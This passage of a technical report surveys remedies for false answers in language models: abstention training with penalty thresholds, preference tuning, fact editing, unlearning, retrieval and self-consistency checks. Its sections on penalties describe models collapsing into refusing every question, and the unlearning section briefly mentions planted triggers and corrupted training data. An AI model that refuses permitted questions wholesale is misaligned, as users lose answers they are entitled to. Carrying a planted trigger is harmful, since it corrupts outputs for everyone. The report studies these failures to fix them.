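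The junk in this experiment consisted of facts that appeared once or not at all, like the dentist's birthday, rather than falsehoods. The result shows that many one-off facts can interfere with learning more common ones, and that a label reduces the interference. It doesn't show that labels protect a model from falsehoods. The models learned almost nothing about the junk people in any case, but in a real corpus a similar label might lead a model to neglect rare facts that somebody will ask about.

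Experiments with real web pages have mostly measured general performance. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses did as well on nine tasks after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion. Labeling pages with their topic or an educational quality score made no noticeable difference. Scrambled web addresses also worked in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which suggests the benefit comes from grouping pages from the same site.

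Such grouping could help with false statements if they are concentrated on certain sites. Suppose the thirty pages with the right year for the bridge are all on encyclopedia sites and the seventy wrong ones are all on forums. A model trained with web addresses can learn to give the right year after an encyclopedia's address and the wrong one after a forum's. But users don't start their questions with an address, and without one the model may again give the wrong year a 70% probability. Developers could add a trusted address to every question, since *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* found that an address in the prompt can steer a model's behaviour.

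That paper also left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would work without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in tests on artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt, though they did better on tasks with longer prompts. This is a reason for concern about unlabelled factual questions, since many are short.

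#### Marking statements as false

A developer could also keep a false statement and add a warning. The position of the warning matters because a language model predicts each token only from the text before it. In "It is a myth that the capital of Australia is Sydney", the warning is part of the context when the model learns to predict "Sydney". In "The capital of Australia is Sydney. This is a myth", the warning comes after "Sydney", so the training program makes exactly the same adjustment for that token as it would for a page that asserts the falsehood.

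Even when a text opens with a warning, some of the association between Australia's capital and Sydney could carry over to ordinary questions about Australia, because training on the text changes weights that the model also uses to answer them. A text that also states the right answer, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra, although many people think it is Sydney", avoids most of this risk because it trains the model to predict the true answer where a user's question would call for it.

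### Comparing the remedies

For most of these methods, the evidence on factual accuracy in pretraining is indirect. The ratings below reflect both how well each method has worked and how closely its tests resemble language model pretraining.

| Remedy | Kind of noise treated | Effect on rare facts | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correction | Errors with known rates for each class | Little help, because the rates are unknown | Strong for images with known rates; weak for text |
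| Robust losses and label smoothing | Mainly random errors | Robust losses slow learning; smoothing changes little | Good for images; mostly theoretical for text |
| Dropping high-loss examples | Isolated errors | Harmful, because rare truths also have high losses | Mixed results in summarisation |
| Early stopping and early-learning regularisation | Random errors in data that the model trains on repeatedly | Early stopping is harmful, because models learn individual facts late | Good for images; weak for pretraining |
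| Confident learning | Isolated errors about well-covered subjects | Cannot tell one-off truths from errors | Good for images; weak for pretraining |
| Quality filtering | Gibberish and poor writing | May remove the only source | Good for general performance; weak for accuracy |
| Fact-checking | Errors that a reliable source can reveal | Helpful if it corrects, often harmful if it deletes | Weak, though the reasoning is sound |
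| Deduplication | Copied errors | May remove useful repetition | Moderate, from small experiments |
| Rewriting | None directly | Improves recall of true and false statements alike | Moderate, with gains on factual tests |
| Source labels | Errors concentrated in certain sources | Uncertain; may favour common facts | Good for training speed; indirect for accuracy |

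## Choosing remedies that act on a pretrained model

Retraining a large model on cleaner text is usually too expensive, so most developers who want fewer false answers have to work with the model they already have. If the model never learned a fact, they can supply it from an outside source or train the model to abstain. If the model learned a popular falsehood, they can try to overwrite that falsehood. If it stored the right answer but fails to retrieve it, or guesses because training rewarded guessing, they can tune it further or change how it generates answers.

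Tuning changes the model's weights once, and the change affects every later answer. Remedies applied while the model is answering don't change the weights, but they usually make each answer slower and more expensive.

### Teaching a model to abstain

The simplest method, which Wee and Baghdadi used, is to fine-tune a model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version called R-Tuning in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong.

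That is a very demanding test of ignorance, because a model with a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. If it is right even once, the question keeps its ordinary label, and the model is trained to answer a question it nearly always gets wrong.

Reinforcement learning allows finer control because it can reward a right answer, penalise a wrong one and do neither when the model abstains. The size of the penalty determines how sure the model should be before it answers.

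### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The denominator is positive, so answering beats abstaining exactly when $p > t$. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right should therefore set the penalty at $0.75/0.25 = 3$.

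| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if $p$ = 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating this rule in the test question itself. Their September 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. The *Nature* version gives the correct figure.

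Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, according to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. GPT-5-thinking-mini had also abstained on some questions it could answer correctly, since it became the more accurate of the two when the question included the scoring rule and an instruction to guess if unsure.

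### What the penalties cost in right answers

Wei and colleagues trained models with a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, without any documents to consult:

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
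| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last version gave 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the version that never abstained. Qwen2.5-7B, which had less knowledge, lost more right answers. Its right answers fell from 28.6% to 18.6%, and its wrong ones from 70.6% to 12.9%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

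A fixed penalty suits only one level of caution, though. A user who wants ideas for a quiz can tolerate more errors than one checking a drug dose. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold the prompt specifies. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model abstained equally often at every threshold.

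He and colleagues trace the failure to a common training method called GRPO. For each question, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, which become −1 and +1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9 and 0, but these also become −1 and +1 after the division, so the larger penalty has no extra effect.

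Their method skips the division. Without it, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by $(1-t)^b$ and raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is better, so the threshold stays at $t$.

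When the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from roughly 55% to 41%, and wrong answers from roughly 26% to 10%.

The method did much worse on SimpleQA Verified, the benchmark closest to the birthday problem. A model with 30 billion parameters missed the requested accuracy there by an average of 37 percentage points. This implies that only about 9% of its answers were right, barely more than the 8% when it was told to answer everything. A penalty can teach a model to act on its uncertainty, but the model also needs an internal signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This model seems to have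 had very little of that signal on these obscure facts.

#### When a model learns to refuse everything

Penalties for wrong answers can also train a model to refuse every question. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and it gains 1 point for each right answer and loses 3 for each wrong one. It averages −1.4 if it answers everything and 0 if it refuses everything, so the training curve shows a large improvement even as the model becomes useless.

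Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model that has almost stopped answering may not recover. Let $a$ be the probability that it answers. The reward's effect on the decision to answer is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when $a$ is 50% and about 0.001 when $a$ is 0.1%. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that term's effect contains the same factor, so it fades too. The proof assumes that answering everything loses points on average and that the model uses a shared, limited measure of confidence for all questions. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training made the model stop answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps.

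*KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Wei and colleagues saw no collapse with the same rewards, so the risk depends on the model and the rest of the training setup.

As a repair, Che and colleagues propose that the model always give an answer and a confidence $c$ during training. It receives a reward for a correct answer, plus a score of $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, reporting 60% scores 0.76 on average and reporting 90% scores only 0.67, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. A separate program then withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. In their experiments, this raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together. In practice, reported confidences can be coarse. In a related method tested by He and colleagues, they all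 came in steps of ten percentage points.

### Preference tuning with a limit

Because direct preference optimisation never stops rewarding a larger gap $\Delta$ between the preferred response and the other one, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on the reward:

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M)\bigr), \qquad M = 3.8\,\exp\left(-\frac{\mathcal{H}}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the original model's predictions and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches $M$, the pair has no further effect on training. This ceiling is 3.8 when the entropy is zero and falls towards 1.4 as the entropy approaches its maximum.

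After eight passes through the preference data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the ceiling and 2,409 without it, a 35.3% reduction. The ceiling also prevented the loss of accuracy that standard training caused, but stopping standard training after the first pass would have avoided 92% as many confident errors as the ceiling did. In single-pass comparisons on four models, the ceiling removed between 2.4% and about 11% of confident errors. It is useful against overtraining but does little about errors the model already makes.

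#### Wrong preference labels

Preference data contain label noise of their own, because raters sometimes choose the false response. Write $z$ for $\beta\Delta$ and $\ell(z)$ for the usual loss $-\ln\sigma(z)$, and suppose raters choose wrongly in a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs. The loss correction for known error rates, which works well on images, simplifies for pairs to

$$\ell(z) - \frac{\varepsilon z}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

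This correction cancels the wrong labels on average, but its extra term rewards a larger $z$ without limit. If a model can memorise individual pairs, the correction would make the model's overconfidence worse.

Label smoothing has the opposite effect. It treats each pair as correctly labelled with weight $1-\varepsilon$ and as reversed with weight $\varepsilon$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

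This is lowest at $z = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or about 2.2 if raters are wrong 10% of the time, so training stops widening the gap at that point. Smoothing therefore looks like the better choice for factual questions.

Both methods assume that mistakes are spread evenly over the pairs. If most raters believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck, they will mark the false answer as better almost every time, and neither method will recover the truth. Checking the factual pairs against a reference would correct these labels.

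### Correcting falsehoods in the weights

Preference tuning can also target misconceptions directly. A developer who knows that a model tends to call Sydney the capital of Australia can train it on pairs in which "Canberra" is the preferred answer. *PretrainRL* takes a similar approach. These methods require someone to supply the right answers, but not to find the false pages in the training data.

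#### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes one association by calculating a new set of weights instead of training on examples. The feed-forward layers inside a language model store many of its associations, and each contains a matrix $W$ that turns an input $k$ into an output $Wk$. Let $k$ be the input that the layer receives for "the capital of Australia", and let $v$ be an output that would lead the model to "Canberra". The simplest edit is

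$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $W'k = v$, as intended. For any other input $k'$, the output changes by $(v - Wk)$ times $\frac{k^\top k'}{k^\top k}$. This factor is 0 for an input unrelated to $k$, so its output stays the same, but an input with a factor of 0.3 gets 30% of the change, even if that is unwanted. The editing method ROME (Meng et al., 2022) refines this formula to reduce the change for inputs that the layer usually receives.

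The same formula suggests why an edit may not spread to all its implications. The question "Which country has Canberra as its capital?" may produce a very different input, in which case the edit barely affects the answer. A correction could spread as poorly as the false capitals did in Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game. Editing is best suited to a short list of important errors, each checked with reworded and reversed questions.

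#### Unlearning false documents

If developers have found some of the false documents, they can try to remove those documents' effects from the model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes untraining, which removes the influence of particular documents, from unlearning, which uses those documents as examples of a broader behaviour or corruption and removes all of it. *Corrective unlearning*, which tries to undo the effect of bad training data when developers have found only part of it, is a form of unlearning in this sense.

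The distinction matters because perfect untraining can leave a falsehood in place. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that even retraining from scratch without the known bad documents falls short of the ideal, because the undiscovered ones stay in the corpus.

In the bridge example, 70 pages give the wrong opening year and 30 give the right one. If developers find half the wrong pages and retrain without them, 35 remain, and the wrong year still has 54% of the mentions. A model that matches these frequencies and uses greedy decoding would still give the wrong year. To make the right year more common, the developers would have to find more than 40 of the 70 wrong pages, or 57%. If 90 pages were wrong and 10 right, they would have to find more than 80 of the 90, or 89%.

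Corrective methods try to do better by generalising from the documents that developers have found. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) uses a small sample of corrupted data and needs no access to the original training set. It first trains the model further on the sample, which makes the corruption worse, and then moves the weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \theta)$$

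Here $\theta$ is the model's original weights, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The paper found that this direction was largely but not entirely separate from what the model had learned from clean data, so a large step can also damage correct knowledge.

How well such methods work depends on the pattern of the errors and the share of them that has been identified. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) classifies the problems by both. Random label noise has low regularity, because the model has to memorise each wrong label separately, while a planted trigger that always produces the same wrong output has high regularity. Earlier methods each worked on only part of this range, and regularity was the main reason they failed. The paper's method performed strongly at low, medium and high regularity, with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted data identified.

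A popular misconception is highly regular, so in principle a small sample of false pages might be enough to unlearn it. But false claims in web text are much less uniform than wrong labels or planted triggers, because people word them in many ways and often mix them with true ones. The evidence from language models is less encouraging. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing songs and books. People making these requests seldom know which documents, quotations and near-copies in the corpus support the behaviour. The paper found that the choice of documents determined both what a model could unlearn and what else was damaged. Choosing documents is probably harder for a myth, because its paraphrases are harder to find than verbatim copies of a song.

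A model can also replace a removed falsehood with a new guess, so editing or preference pairs seem more direct when the false claim and its correction are both known. Corrective unlearning makes more sense when one kind of source, such as a network of propaganda sites, introduced many related falsehoods that nobody can list in full.

### Measures at answering time

#### Retrieval

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents, or the web, and adds what it finds to the prompt. This is the only remedy here that can supply a rare fact the model never learned without any further training. Wei and colleagues tested it on the same four sets of questions:

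| Model | Right, without documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, without documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1% | 37.7% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7% | 38.6% | 61.4% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for abstaining over guessing | 31.0% | 44.4% | 20.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded for abstaining over guessing | 18.6% | 37.6% | 12.9% | 14.6% |

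Retrieved documents increased right answers in every case, but they substantially reduced wrong answers only for the untuned Qwen model. For the untuned Llama model, the extra right answers seem to have replaced abstentions. Because documents mainly added right answers and abstention training removed wrong ones, the two methods complement each other.

Kalai and colleagues explain that search alone does not remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when the search finds no answer. Search can also bring in new falsehoods, as Google confirmed had happened with its mistaken image overviews, so the choice of sources matters as much as it does in pretraining.

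#### Asking twice

*Self-consistency* compares several answers to the same question. In a simple version tested by Kalai and colleagues, a model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. The table shows results for 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, after the check |
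|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of these four models from 2025, but it lowered accuracy for all four, so developers competing on accuracy have a reason not to use it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where the model used it to pick the better of two answers. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

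The check works when false answers vary, but when the model repeats the same false answer, the check can increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a model gives the wrong year for the bridge 70% of the time and the right year 30% of the time, two answers agree on the wrong year 49% of the time and on the right year 9% of the time. The model makes fewer false statements, but 84% of the answers that pass the check are wrong, up from 70% without it.

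#### Five defences against confident errors

Confident errors are the kind that tend to recur, and measures at answering time remove few of them. Huang and colleagues tested five on 4,422 questions with a post-trained Llama 3 8B, which made 324 confident errors to begin with:

| Defence | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| A prompt that asks for uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
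| Asking the model to review its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Self-consistency with ten answers | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Layer-contrast decoding | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Abstaining when entropy is high | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The paper describes all five as keeping at least 97% of the right answers, but only three did according to its own figures. Asking for a review especially harmed Llama 3.1 8B, which kept just 1.9% of its right answers.

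These results are compatible with the large benefit from asking twice. Kalai and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including the many that change from one attempt to the next, while Huang and colleagues counted only those to which the model gave a very high probability. They also used a much smaller model and did not test retrieval or a model trained to think before answering.

### From measurements to remedies

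A few inexpensive tests can narrow the choice of remedy. Developers can take a question the model gets wrong and ask it ten times at the usual temperature and once with greedy decoding. They can then supply a passage that leads up to the fact without stating it, as Calderon and colleagues did to test what a model has stored. If they have the training data, they can also search it for the false answer.

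| Result | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Right with greedy decoding, wrong in some samples | Sampling | A lower temperature |
| The same wrong answer nearly every time, found on many pages | A systematic error in the data | Retrieval from a trusted source, then preference pairs or an edit |
| The same wrong answer nearly every time, found on no page | A confident guess, or accurate text that misled the model | Retrieval, then training that penalises wrong answers |
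| Different wrong answers, and still wrong after the passage | A missing fact | Retrieval, or abstention if no source exists |
| Wrong when asked directly, right after the passage | Failed recall | Thinking, then retrieval |

Suppose a model has a systematic misconception about the year a bridge opened. It gives the same wrong year in seven of ten samples and the right year in the other three. Greedy decoding also gives the wrong year, and a search of the training data finds that year on seventy pages. Lowering the temperature or adding a consistency check would make a larger share of the answers it gives false. A 75% confidence threshold would stop the model from answering if its confidence were an accurate 70%, but post-training may have raised that confidence to 95%. The developers should have the model consult a reliable source about the bridge and, if users often ask about it, correct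 the year with preference pairs or an edit. They should then ask the model which bridge opened in that year to test whether the correction carries over. They should also flag the seventy pages for the next pretraining run.

Suppose a model is asked for a rare fact, such as a dentist's birthday, and gives nine different dates in ten attempts. It still gets the date wrong when prompted with the text of her obituary up to that point, and the training data mention the date once or not at all. Neither cleaning the corpus nor letting the model reason before answering would help, because it has not learned the date. If the obituary is online, retrieval can supply the date. Otherwise the model should abstain, and checking whether its repeated answers agree would usually make it do so here. Fine-tuning it on the birthdays of a thousand other dentists would be a mistake, since that could teach it to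 give a date whenever asked for one.

The model sometimes fails to retrieve a fact it has stored. For example, it gives the wrong name when asked who played bass in Love and Money, but when given the Wikipedia article up to the bassist's name, it continues with "Bobby Paterson" in seven of eight attempts. Adding training text about the band is unlikely to be the most efficient remedy. The developers should first let the model think before it answers. If it then gives the right name, the same fix will probably work for similar questions. If it doesn't, they should search the corpus for the wrong name, because a popular false answer may be interfering with retrieval. Training the model to abstain would remove the false name, but it would also hide the correct answer that the model has stored.
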